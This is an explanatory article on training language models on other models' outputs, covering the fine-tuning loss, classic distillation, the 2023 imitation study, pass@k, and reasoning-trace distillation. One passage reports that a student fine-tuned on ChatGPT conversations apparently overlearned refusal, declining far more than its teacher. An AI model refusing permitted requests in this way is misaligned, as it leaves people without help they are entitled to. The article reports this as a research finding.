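# Does fine-tuning a language model on another model's outputs make it more capable?

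## How a model is trained on another model's outputs

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. To produce a reply, a program draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The network acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it is trained to predict the next token on a very large corpus of web pages, books and source code. The result is a base model, which continues text and so may not answer a request. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the online textbook RLHF Book, gives the example that a base model may follow "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?"

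Developers turn a pretrained model into one that answers requests by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it on pairs of requests and responses to predict the responses token by token. People wrote many of the early responses, but another model now usually writes them. In *Lecture 7* of a course on the stages after pretraining, Nathan Lambert judges that synthetic text has "largely won" here. The model that writes the responses is called the teacher, the model that learns from them is the student, and supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's outputs is imitation. Many people also call this "distillation", which Anthropic defined in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) as training a less capable model on a stronger one's outputs. Anthropic added that AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

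Whether the student becomes more capable has been disputed since 2023, when one experiment found that students copied the teacher's style but little of its ability.

### From prompts to a trained student

A developer first collects or generates prompts. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) did both in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. To test broad imitation, which uses varied requests to try to copy the teacher's abilities in general, they gathered existing conversations with ChatGPT: about 50,000 dialogues from a sharing website, some 27,000 responses from a question-answering corpus and 10,000 exchanges from chat servers. They also tested task-specific imitation, which uses requests of one kind to try to copy one ability, in this case answering factual questions about things with a Wikipedia entry. They took ten question-answer pairs, showed ChatGPT five at a time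 and asked for similar but distinct ones, until they had 6,000 more.

That second method is close to the standard recipe. In *Lecture 2* of the same course, Lambert says that a developer starts with good prompts, often written by people, uses a strong model to generate modified versions, and then has a strong model answer all of the prompts.

The next step is to sample the responses, which now involves much more text than it did in 2023. According to Lambert, Stanford's Alpaca dataset from that year had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, while OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 dataset for training reasoning, had 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens. The average rose from roughly 200 tokens per prompt to more than 8,000. Most of the extra length comes from reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer.

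The developer then filters the collected data. Gudibande and colleagues removed repeated queries and conversations in languages other than English, which cut their website dialogues from 90,000 to 50,000. Where a computer can check the responses, the developer can filter more strictly, discarding those whose final number doesn't match the known answer or programs that fail their tests. This matters because the training step that follows works the same way whether or not a response is right.

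To fine-tune the student, software joins each prompt and response into one sequence, with special markers to show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The student processes the whole sequence, but only its predictions of the response tokens are used to update its weights. Masking the prompt in this way is common but not required. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that training on every token is reasonable when the model should be able to generate every part of the text, as with a dialogue model that plays both sides. The updates are smaller than in pretraining. For the open model OLMo 2, according to the RLHF Book, the peak learning rate (which scales each adjustment to the weights) fell from 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining to 1 × 10⁻⁵ in supervised fine-tuning, a factor of thirty.

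### What the loss minimises

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the teacher's response, and $p_\theta$ for the student's probabilities, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. The loss on one response is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Each term is a penalty for one token. If the student gave the teacher's token a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1; at 0.5 it is about 0.7, and at 0.01 about 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the sum. Pretraining uses the same loss on different text. Since the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the sum is $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, the negative log-probability of the full response.

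Now average over all the responses $y$ that the teacher might have written, with the teacher's own probabilities $q(y \mid x)$ as weights. Adding and subtracting $\sum q \log q$ splits the average in two:

$$-\sum_y q(y \mid x)\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \underbrace{-\sum_y q(y \mid x)\log q(y \mid x)}_{\text{entropy of the teacher}} + \underbrace{\sum_y q(y \mid x)\log\frac{q(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}}_{\text{KL divergence from teacher to student}}$$

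The entropy depends only on the teacher, so minimising the loss means minimising the KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. Suppose the teacher answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time, and the student gives each answer 50% of the time. The average loss is 0.69, of which 0.19 is the divergence and 0.50 is the teacher's entropy, which would remain even if the student matched the teacher exactly.

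Training of this kind teaches the student to imitate the teacher, so it moves the student towards the truth only as far as the teacher's text is true. Filtering the teacher's outputs for correctness changes the target to the outputs that passed, so a student can in principle become more reliable than its teacher. The loss is averaged only over prompts in the dataset, and what the student does with other prompts depends on how it generalises. The penalty grows without limit as the student's probability for something the teacher often writes approaches zero. A small student therefore has to spread its probability over everything the teacher tends to write, including text it has no good way of producing.

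### Distillation on probabilities and distillation on text

The older and narrower sense of "distillation" comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. Their student learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities, where ordinary training supplies one correct label. Those probabilities contain a good deal that the label leaves out. An image classifier may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, and yet that chance is many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot. To bring such small numbers into play, Hinton and colleagues computed the probabilities at a raised temperature $T$: they divided the network's raw scores $z_i$ by $T$ before turning them into probabilities,

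$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)},$$

so that a higher $T$ flattens the distribution.

On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network (the teacher) made 67 errors, and a smaller one (the student) made 146 with ordinary training. The student made 74 when it was also trained to match the teacher's softened probabilities. In another run, the student's training images included no 3s. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after the researchers corrected a single number, its built-in bias against answering "3". It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher assigned to images of other digits.

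Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, applied the idea to text, in machine translation. Their word-level version trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for the entire vocabulary at each position in a sentence. Their sequence-level version aims to match the teacher's distribution over complete sentences, which cannot be computed directly because there are too many possible sentences. Kim and Rush therefore replaced the distribution with the best sentence that a search through the teacher's likely outputs could find, and trained the student on it with the ordinary loss. On average, that sentence held only 1.3% of the teacher's probability in one language pair and 2.3% in another, but the method still beat the word-level version from English to German. The best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss in quality. A footnote mentions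 the alternative of sampling sentences from the teacher at random, which is how developers practise imitation today.

When the teacher is a closed model, one that a company offers only through a paid interface, developers can usually train only on its text. Gudibande and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a customer could send such a model any input but could not see its next-token probabilities. Matching those probabilities token by token would also require, as Lambert notes, that the teacher and student divide text into the same tokens, and models from different companies generally do not. Training on text avoids both problems, but the student needs more examples because one sampled token carries less information than a full probability distribution. Lambert observes that closed models have since stopped returning their reasoning traces, and OpenAI's September 2026 notice, *Disrupting a coordinated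 model-distillation campaign*, refers to protected reasoning that can contain information "withheld from the final answer". Developers who want to train on traces have turned more often to teachers whose weights are public.

### What "more capable" can mean

Much of the evidence on imitation comes from programming, where a computer can check an answer by running it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems that each ask for one Python function that must pass a set of tests. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), which has 974 short Python tasks for entry-level programmers, with three tests each. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) takes problems from programming contests and records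 the date of each, so an evaluator can test a model only on problems newer than its training data.

At minimum, a claim of improvement means that the student scores higher than it did before fine-tuning. Such a gain is easy to achieve but hard to interpret, because fine-tuning can raise a model's score without adding to its knowledge. For example, a base model that responds to a question about the capital of France with a question about Germany may well have "Paris" stored in its weights, and a little fine-tuning can get it to give that answer. Training a model to use an ability it already has is called elicitation. Austin and colleagues fine-tuned models on only 374 MBPP programming problems with human-written solutions, and scores rose by about 10 percentage points at most model sizes. So few short programs probably taught the models little about programming and mainly showed them what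 kind of answer to give.

A stronger claim is that the student has moved closer to its teacher. The share of the gap closed puts a number on this:

$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{\text{student after training} - \text{student before}}{\text{teacher} - \text{student before}}$$

In a speech recognition experiment by Hinton and colleagues, a single network classified 58.9% of sound frames correctly, ten networks averaged together reached 61.1%, and a single network that had learned from the ten reached 60.8%. Learning from the ten therefore added 1.9 points and closed 86% of the 2.2-point gap. A student that improved from 10% to 30% under a teacher at 90% would gain about ten times as many points but close only a quarter of its gap. The points gained and the share of the gap closed are therefore not much use without each other, and the share is very sensitive to small changes in score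 when the teacher's lead is small.

A student trained on 6,000 Wikipedia-style questions should get better at Wikipedia-style questions, and for task-specific imitation that may be enough. Broad imitation is meant to improve the student on tasks for which nobody collected examples, and only a test outside the training data can show whether it does. A well-known benchmark may still be too similar to the training data. Jain and colleagues found a group of models, most of them fine-tuned open models, that did well on HumanEval but poorly on LiveCodeBench, and suspected that they were overfitted to HumanEval.

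The most demanding claim is that the student now solves problems that it could not solve before in many tries. Testing this takes pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Drawing exactly $k$ answers per problem gives a noisy estimate, so Chen and colleagues draw a larger number $n$, count the correct ones $c$, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

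averaged over all problems. The fraction is the share of possible $k$-answer selections that contain no correct answer. Take 10 samples of which 2 are correct. Pass@1 is 1 − 8/10, or 20%. For pass@5 there are 252 ways to pick five answers from the ten, and 56 of them miss both correct ones, so the result is 1 − 56/252, about 78%. The tempting shortcut $1 - (1 - 0.2)^5$ gives 67%, and Chen and colleagues show that this estimate is biased.

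A model can solve far more problems with many tries than with one. Codex, the code-writing model that Chen and colleagues built, solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. On one problem, its chance of success per sample was 0.005. At that rate, a model has a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 tries and a 99% chance in 1,000. If imitation raised such a student's chance to 50% per try, its pass@1 on the problem would rise a hundredfold, but this would be elicitation, because the student could already write the program occasionally before training. A rise in pass@k at large $k$ is better evidence of a new ability, though no finite number of failures proves that the old chance was zero.

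Pass@$k$ can be misleading when $k$ is large. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing reaches a pass@10 of 94%, so the measure suits programs and long proofs better than short answers. Temperature also affects pass@$k$ because it changes how varied a model's samples are. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Comparing a student before and after training at one fixed temperature can therefore make a change in variety look like a change in ability.

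## The 2023 experiment that found copied style and little copied ability

In early 2023, Meta released LLaMA, a family of base models that researchers could obtain and fine-tune. Within weeks, two groups reported that fine-tuning LLaMA on the outputs of OpenAI's models had brought it close to those models for a few hundred dollars.

In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, the version with seven billion weights, on 52,000 responses from text-davinci-003, a close relative of ChatGPT. The responses cost less than $500 and the training less than $100. Five of the researchers then compared the two models' answers without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 of the comparisons and lost 89.

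A bigger claim followed just over two weeks later, in LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023). LMSYS, a group of researchers from five universities, trained LLaMA 13B on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, and claimed that the resulting model had more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality. They had GPT-4 score both models' answers to 80 questions, with each answer marked out of ten. Vicuna's total was 638 and ChatGPT's was 693, a ratio of 92%. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" in a footnote, and the scoring was generous. In a separate comparison, the original LLaMA 13B got 513 points to Vicuna's 694, or 74%, although base models often fail to follow a request at all.

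The Alpaca and Vicuna teams both admitted weaknesses in their models. Alpaca wrongly gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, and Vicuna was poor at reasoning and mathematics. Many people in the technology industry still came to believe that closed models would soon have no advantage, according to Gudibande and colleagues. Their May 2023 study tested that belief by fine-tuning models on ChatGPT's outputs.

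### High ratings and flat benchmarks

The students were GPT-2, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights, and LLaMA 7B and 13B. Gudibande and colleagues varied the amount of ChatGPT output from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens and trained on it for a single pass. The data for broad imitation covered many kinds of requests. In a sample of 50 from its largest source, 31% were writing tasks, 16% were general questions and 16% were requests for code.

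In the human evaluation, about 70 crowd workers compared a student's answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts that were not in the training data. Three workers judged each pair without knowing which model had written which answer. They rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. That figure includes ties, but it fits the claims that LMSYS and others had made.

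The researchers then ran three standard tests. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Natural Questions has questions about facts found in Wikipedia, and software marks an answer correct only if it matches a reference answer. HumanEval is the set of Python problems. As the 13B student received more of ChatGPT's conversations, its scores on all three tests stayed flat or fell, and it did no better than LLaMA 13B had done before any imitation. Using a larger base model raised scores on every test. The crowd ratings also stopped rising early as the amount of data grew.

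### The Natural Questions scores

The same students did much better when the training data resembled the test. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), the conference version of the study, reported results for two tasks. For Natural Questions, the targeted data was the set of 6,000 generated question-answer pairs. For news summaries, it was ChatGPT's summaries of up to 200,000 Reddit passages. The summary score measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

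| Model and imitation data | Natural Questions | Share of gap closed | News summaries | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, none | 17 | | 22.1 | |
| LLaMA 7B, broad | 10 | −50% | 28.7 | 37% |
| LLaMA 7B, targeted | 22 | 36% | 29.2 | 40% |
| LLaMA 13B, none | 20 | | 27.3 | |
| LLaMA 13B, broad | 15 | −45% | 30.7 | 27% |
| LLaMA 13B, targeted | 27 | 64% | 33.6 | 50% |
| ChatGPT | 31 | | 39.9 | |

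On Natural Questions, the 7B model scored 17 before imitation training, 14 points behind ChatGPT's 31. Training on the broad imitation data lowered its score to 10, widening the gap by 50%. Training on the targeted data, 6,000 short examples, raised its score to 22, closing 36% of the gap. That was higher than the 13B model's score of 20 without imitation training. The 13B model started 11 points behind ChatGPT. The broad data lowered its score by 5 points, widening the gap by 45%, and the targeted data raised it by 7 points, closing 64% of the gap.

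The 6,000 examples probably didn't teach the students many of the facts in the test, since ChatGPT had invented the examples' questions from ten seeds. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers tested the original LLaMA 7B on Natural Questions with different numbers of solved examples in the prompt. It scored 16.8 with none, 22.0 with five and 26.1 with 64. Five examples in the prompt therefore gave the same score as fine-tuning on 6,000. The comparison is slightly uncertain because Gudibande and colleagues say in one place that their test used three examples and in another that it used none, though their starting score of 17 suggests they used none. If the comparison holds, the 7B model's gain was elicitation, meaning that it already had the answers and learned to give them in the expected form.

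The fall from 17 to 10 may also have more to do with how the answers were worded than with what the model knew. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, checked by hand how various models had answered 301 questions from Natural Questions. Exact matching counted 12.6% of the answers from text-davinci-003 (Alpaca's teacher) as right, but human judges accepted 71.4%. Many of the answers that exact matching rejected were right but too wordy, such as a full sentence about Michael Jordan's return to basketball where the reference answer was "1995". Putting 64 examples in the prompt raised the model's exact-match score by 21 points but its score from the human judges by only 4.

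A student that has just learned to write like a chatbot could lose points in the same way. In the prompt they printed in 2024, Gudibande and colleagues asked for "one to two words at most", which would limit the problem if the student followed the instruction. They didn't discuss this explanation. They attributed the losses to a mismatch between conversational training data and the tests, and left open whether mixing in some pretraining text would prevent the losses.

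The news summaries are an exception to the pattern. Broad imitation closed about a third of the gap on them, even though only 4% of the sampled requests asked for a summary. A summary of the right length and structure will share more words with the reference, so learning ChatGPT's form could raise the score by itself.

### What the students did copy

Gudibande and colleagues measured style by comparing each student's answer with ChatGPT's answer to the same prompt. For a ceiling, they asked ChatGPT a second time and compared its two answers. When ChatGPT's first answer included a list, LLaMA's also included one 13% of the time before imitation training, 50% after training on 20 million tokens and 81% after 150 million. ChatGPT's second answer included one 83% of the time. GPT-4 judged 57% of LLaMA's answers to be authoritative in tone before imitation training and 98% after, the same share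 as ChatGPT's. The correlation between the lengths of LLaMA's and ChatGPT's answers rose from −0.11 to 0.62, against a ceiling of 0.67.

These gains closed 97% of the gap for lists, 100% for tone and 94% for length. Tone had reached 99% after only 20 million training tokens.

In one example from the paper, someone asks how "actor-critic" methods in reinforcement learning improve on an older algorithm called REINFORCE. ChatGPT and the student both open with an overview, list the differences and close with a summary. ChatGPT's answer is mostly right, but the student's answer includes the false claim that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action. REINFORCE has no critic, which is what distinguishes it from actor-critic methods.

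The students also wrote less toxic text than LLaMA when given openings likely to lead to offensive language, because they had learned to decline as ChatGPT does. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, saw a larger effect when they fine-tuned LLaMA on shared ChatGPT conversations. With prompts written to draw out hateful text, the 13B model's toxic responses fell from 82.6% to 2.5%. ChatGPT's own rate was 27.7%, and Wang and colleagues suspected that the student had overlearned refusal. Imitation gives developers a cheap way to copy this behaviour, and Gudibande and colleagues recommended it for that purpose when the base model is already strong.

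### Why the raters missed the missing ability

Someone who doesn't know reinforcement learning can't see what is wrong with the answer about REINFORCE without looking it up, and crowd workers have little time for that. Gudibande and colleagues also removed all coding requests from the human evaluation because crowd workers couldn't judge them reliably. That was sensible, but it removed the questions on which a weak student model would have failed most visibly.

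Although GPT-4 has much broader knowledge than a typical crowd worker, it showed the same trends as a judge, with a somewhat stronger preference for ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues found one likely reason when they fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on a dozen different datasets and used GPT-4 to compare each student with text-davinci-003. A student's win rate correlated at 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens per answer. GPT-4's judgments probably depended on more than word count, but long, varied answers clearly did very well.

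LMSYS ran into the same problem in its follow-up paper, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). GPT-4 rated LLaMA 7B 2.74 out of ten before fine-tuning, 5.95 after training on a selection of 3,000 conversations, and 6.00 after training on the full dataset, which had about 77 times as many tokens. The model's MMLU scores at the same three stages were 35.2, 37.3 and 47.1. The smaller dataset therefore produced most of the rise in GPT-4's rating but little of the improvement in knowledge.

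Preference ratings can still reveal a gap in ability if answering the questions well requires that ability. In the same paper's pairwise comparisons, Vicuna 13B won 40% of the time in writing, and GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, won 51%. In mathematics, Vicuna won 18% and GPT-3.5 won 64%. Averaging over everyday requests hides differences like this.

### Does "false promise" follow?

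Gudibande and colleagues concluded from these results that imitation was a "false promise". Matching ChatGPT in general would take either an enormous imitation dataset or a better base model, and they advised open-source developers to work on better base models. They argued that ChatGPT had learned far more from the web than LLaMA had, and that a small dataset couldn't make up the difference because fine-tuning mostly draws out what a model learned in pretraining. LLaMA 13B was pretrained on a trillion tokens, about 6,700 times as many as in the largest imitation dataset.

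Other groups reproduced part of the result. When Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA 13B on shared ChatGPT conversations, its HumanEval score barely changed (16.2% before, 16.1% after), and its score on factual questions without a source text fell from 11.5 to 7.1. Its MMLU score rose by only 1.3 points when the prompt contained five solved examples, as in Gudibande's test, but by 7 points when the prompt contained none. Fine-tuning and solved examples seem to help the model in much the same way here, so imitation adds little when the prompt already includes examples.

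On grade-school mathematics, however, Wang and colleagues saw the 13B student improve from 14.5% to 27.0% when it wrote out its working, which closed a fifth of the gap to ChatGPT. It showed no gain when it had to answer directly, and the 7B student's scores moved by a point or less either way. Gudibande and colleagues added a similar mathematics test to the 2024 version of their paper and reported no improvement. The evidence on MMLU also conflicts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reports a rise from 47.0 to 52.1 for the 13B student, again with five examples in the prompt. The groups used overlapping but different sets of conversations and different training settings, so it is hard to tell why their results disagree. Still, the reported gains make "flat on every benchmark" too strong as a general description of how training on ChatGPT's conversations affected LLaMA.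 Wang and colleagues replied directly that imitation data could bring significant gains if it covered enough skills, though their own best students also stayed well behind ChatGPT.

The experiment also covered only a narrow range of students and data. All three students were small and, by later standards, briefly pretrained. The training responses were ordinary chat answers. They averaged 358 tokens in the copy of the shared conversations that Wang and colleagues used, compared with more than 8,000 in OpenThoughts 3, so few would have contained long worked reasoning. The researchers didn't filter out wrong answers, so the students also learned from ChatGPT's mistakes. Adding more of this data produced no gain, but that doesn't rule out gains from checked solutions or full reasoning traces.

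The advice to improve base models is based on a comparison of three of them. Gudibande and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they used size as a stand-in for base-model quality, which also depends on pretraining data and design. GPT-2 and LLaMA differ in all of these, so comparing GPT-2 at 1.5 billion weights with LLaMA at 7 billion doesn't isolate the effect of size. The comparison also leaves out cost. LMSYS put the pretraining of LLaMA 13B at 135,000 GPU-hours, while its own fine-tuning took one day on eight GPUs, or 192 GPU-hours. A developer with a few hundred dollars can afford only more conversations, even though a better base model may well help more.

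Gudibande and colleagues listed three further confounders themselves:

- ChatGPT may have seen some of the test questions in pretraining. That would inflate its scores and make the gap look wider than it was, though it wouldn't explain why a student's own score fell.
- They used the teacher only as a source of text to copy. A developer could also have it judge the student's answers and train the student on those judgements.
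- They gathered the data by simple means, and a method that chose the most informative prompts might have achieved more with the same number of tokens.

The targeted result limits how broadly the title can be read. A developer who wanted a model for short factual questions could close 64% of the gap to ChatGPT with 6,000 examples that ChatGPT had generated. The elicitation explanation makes this weak evidence for the transfer of new knowledge, but the gain is still useful, since a customer is better off with a model that gives the answer than with one that merely has it stored. The remaining claim is that broad imitation, using around 100,000 varied chat exchanges, did not give a small base model ChatGPT's general knowledge or programming skill. The 2024 abstract is closer to this narrower claim. It no longer calls imitation a false promise outright, and says it can be useful for teaching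 a model to follow instructions and avoid toxic output.

Student models and training text have changed so much since the study that it is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what imitation can do. Researchers still cite it, often for a more modest point. For example, *Imprinting* (2026), a paper on how a teacher's behavioural tendencies pass to its students, cites it to say that imitation "does not necessarily recover" the teacher's abilities. Later experiments have produced different results. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports that learning from a stronger teacher raised a small student's pass@k as well as its accuracy, provided the teacher's responses introduced new knowledge.

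## What reasoning traces transfer that short answers do not

The best evidence that imitation can make a model more capable comes from students trained on reasoning traces, rather than on finished chat answers as in the 2023 experiment. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, and six smaller open models fine-tuned on R1's outputs. The smallest had 1.5 billion weights, the same size as the GPT-2 that Gudibande and colleagues used. It solved 28.9% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. GPT-4o, a far larger chat model from OpenAI, solved 9.3%.

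### Why an answer alone teaches little

A student model trained only on answers has to predict "1312" immediately after the question 37 × 48 − 29 × 16. It may be able to narrow the answer to numbers near 1,300 that end in 2, which leaves perhaps 50 candidates. If it spreads its probability evenly over them, the correct answer gets 2% and the loss is about 3.9 nats. Training then raises the probability of 1312 after this question, but the target doesn't show how to calculate it. The student can lower its loss by memorising the question and answer, which won't help it with 38 × 47 − 26 × 19.

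A trace for the same sum might run:

- 37 × 50 = 1,850
- 37 × 2 = 74
- 1,850 − 74 = 1,776
- 30 × 16 = 480
- 480 − 16 = 464
- 1,776 − 464 = 1,312

Even a small model can do each of these six steps nearly every time. If it gives each correct result a probability of 97%, the penalties are 0.03 per step and 0.18 in total, and it gets the right answer 83% of the time when it follows the steps. It still has to learn which step to take next, and this carries over to other arithmetic problems.

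Writing out the steps also lets the student do more computation before it answers. A network does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so to answer immediately it must fit two multiplications and a subtraction into a token or two. Once it has written 1,776, it can read that number back instead of working it out again. A student that learns to write traces therefore learns to use more tokens, and so more computation, on each question.

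Long problems also require the student to catch its own mistakes. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete a 100-step chain correctly only about 5% of the time if it never corrects an error. R1's traces contain many checks and fresh starts, so they include examples of noticing errors and recovering from them.

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model with 32 billion weights, on about 4,600 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model. The model's average answer to a 2024 AIME problem grew from 825 tokens to 15,902, and its score rose from 16.7% to 40.0%. When they instead trained the original model on short worked solutions, its average answer shrank to 687 tokens and its score fell to 13.3%. Training on the short solutions also lowered its score on MATH-500, a set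 of easier competition problems, by 14 points. The short solutions came from a public dataset rather than from QwQ, so length wasn't the only difference, but training on solutions that showed some working was clearly not enough to raise the model's scores.

### DeepSeek's six students

DeepSeek trained its student models using only supervised fine-tuning on 800,000 samples generated with R1. To isolate the effect of the training method, it also trained the 32B base model for more than 10,000 steps by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The table gives pass@1 scores. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

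| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B student of R1 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| 7B student of R1 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| 32B student of R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| 32B base, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The 32B student beat the reinforcement-trained model on every test, by 26 points on the AIME and 17 on LiveCodeBench. DeepSeek didn't report the base model's AIME score. If it was close to the 16.7% that Li and colleagues give for the chat version of the same model, the student closed about 89% of the AIME gap between the base model and R1.

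The comparison is stronger evidence about cost than about which method is better in principle, because the student benefited from reinforcement learning that DeepSeek had already done on a model with 671 billion weights. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the economical choice for small models, but that going beyond the best existing models may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

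The gains were also uneven. The 1.5B student beat GPT-4o at mathematics but scored only 33.8% on the science questions, where guessing gets 25%. On programming, it scored about half as high as GPT-4o. A small model can learn from traces how to organise a calculation, but they probably can't supply all the chemistry it never learned.

### Does the student solve new problems?

Higher pass@1 could still come from eliciting ability the base model already had. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for new ability by drawing many samples per problem from the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version trained by reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek's 7B student, which started from the same base.

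Reinforcement learning helped when each model had one try at a problem. With more tries, the base model caught up with its trained version and then overtook it. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in other model families and in programming and visual problems. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32B base model was about 9 points ahead of its reinforcement-trained version at 128 tries. Lucky guesses don't explain much of this. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and for 24 of them they found at least one solution with sound reasoning. Reinforcement learning had made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve, but they had lost the ability to solve some that they used to solve only occasionally.

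The distilled student's pass@k curve, by contrast, stayed well above the base model's across the whole range of $k$. Yue and colleagues concluded that the student had learned new reasoning patterns from R1. A lead that persists at large $k$ is hard to explain by elicitation alone.

This evidence still comes from only one student trained on one teacher's outputs. Yue and colleagues used models that others had already trained, so they didn't match the training data for the two methods, and the student had seen 800,000 samples. Giving each model the same number of tries also doesn't equalize computation, since a model trained on long traces generates far more tokens per try.

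Li and colleagues' results point more towards elicitation. They compared a fine-tuned student's single answer with the best of several answers from the same model before fine-tuning, chosen by a checker that had the correct solution. On OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, fine-tuning helped about as much as drawing 2 to 16 samples, depending on the student model, and the original models kept improving beyond 128 samples. Models that gained little from repeated sampling also gained little from the traces. On the same benchmark, the 32B student trained on QwQ's traces used 8,616 tokens per answer, up from 1,275 before fine-tuning, so one long attempt used about as many tokens as seven short ones. The student's practical advantage is that it doesn't need a checker to pick the right attempt.

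Both results can be true. Much of the rise in pass@1 may come from problems that the 7B student could already solve in a few tries before fine-tuning. But the gap that remains at large $k$ suggests that the student also learned from R1's traces to solve some problems it effectively couldn't solve before.

### How many traces, and how much of each one

More reasoning traces do help, although more chat data hadn't helped LLaMA in 2023. For *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in over 1,000 controlled experiments. Scores rose as they increased the number of examples from 316 to 31,600, so they built a set of 1.2 million, with 850,000 in mathematics, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science. The student's average across 12 tests rose from 24.0 to 55.3, compared with 42.9 for DeepSeek's 7B student. On HMMT, a 2025 mathematics contest they had kept out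 of their development tests, its score rose from 2.0 to 42.7.

A small student may need a lot of data before it improves. A 7B model trained on an earlier set of 17,000 R1 traces scored 14.3 on the 2024 AIME, no better than the 15.0 it scored before that training. When Li and colleagues trained their 32B student on the same traces, its score rose from 16.7 to 56.7. The 7B model scored 29.3 with 114,000 examples and 60.7 with about a million. The larger sets also had better questions, so the number of examples doesn't account for the whole rise.

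Some findings about data quality were unexpected. Asking the teacher for 16 answers to each question worked about as well as finding more questions. Removing answers that looked wrong didn't help. With the same amount of data, training on mathematics answers that a GPT model had approved gave an average score of 40.0, while training on a random selection gave 41.6. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1 by about two points, although it is the weaker model.

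The gains did not extend to every task. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, the student's score fell from 12.7 to 10.2 after training. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports that the student averaged 0.6 on tasks where a model has to act over many steps, such as repairing real software or working in a terminal. DeepSeek's 7B student averaged 0.5, and Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model of similar size built for terminal work, averaged 26.0. Traces from contest problems evidently did little to prepare these students for acting on a computer.

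One can find out what a reasoning trace contributes by removing it and training on the answer alone. Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) did this in *Compress-Distill*, using about 283,000 questions, mostly in medicine and mathematics. They trained students on a large model's full traces, on versions shortened by another model, or on only the final answers. These answers were the known correct ones, so the students trained only on answers learned nothing from the teacher.

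A 9B student reached 86.2% accuracy when trained on full traces and 78.1% when trained on answers alone. Traces summarized to 14% of their length gave 83.0%. Summarizing them to 9% gave 81.5%, which kept about two fifths of the eight-point gain from full traces. The gain was larger for a 0.8B student, which scored 52.8% with full traces and 39.0% with answers alone. The largest test used medical multiple-choice questions, where written reasoning probably matters less than in mathematics, so these figures may understate how much traces help with harder math problems.

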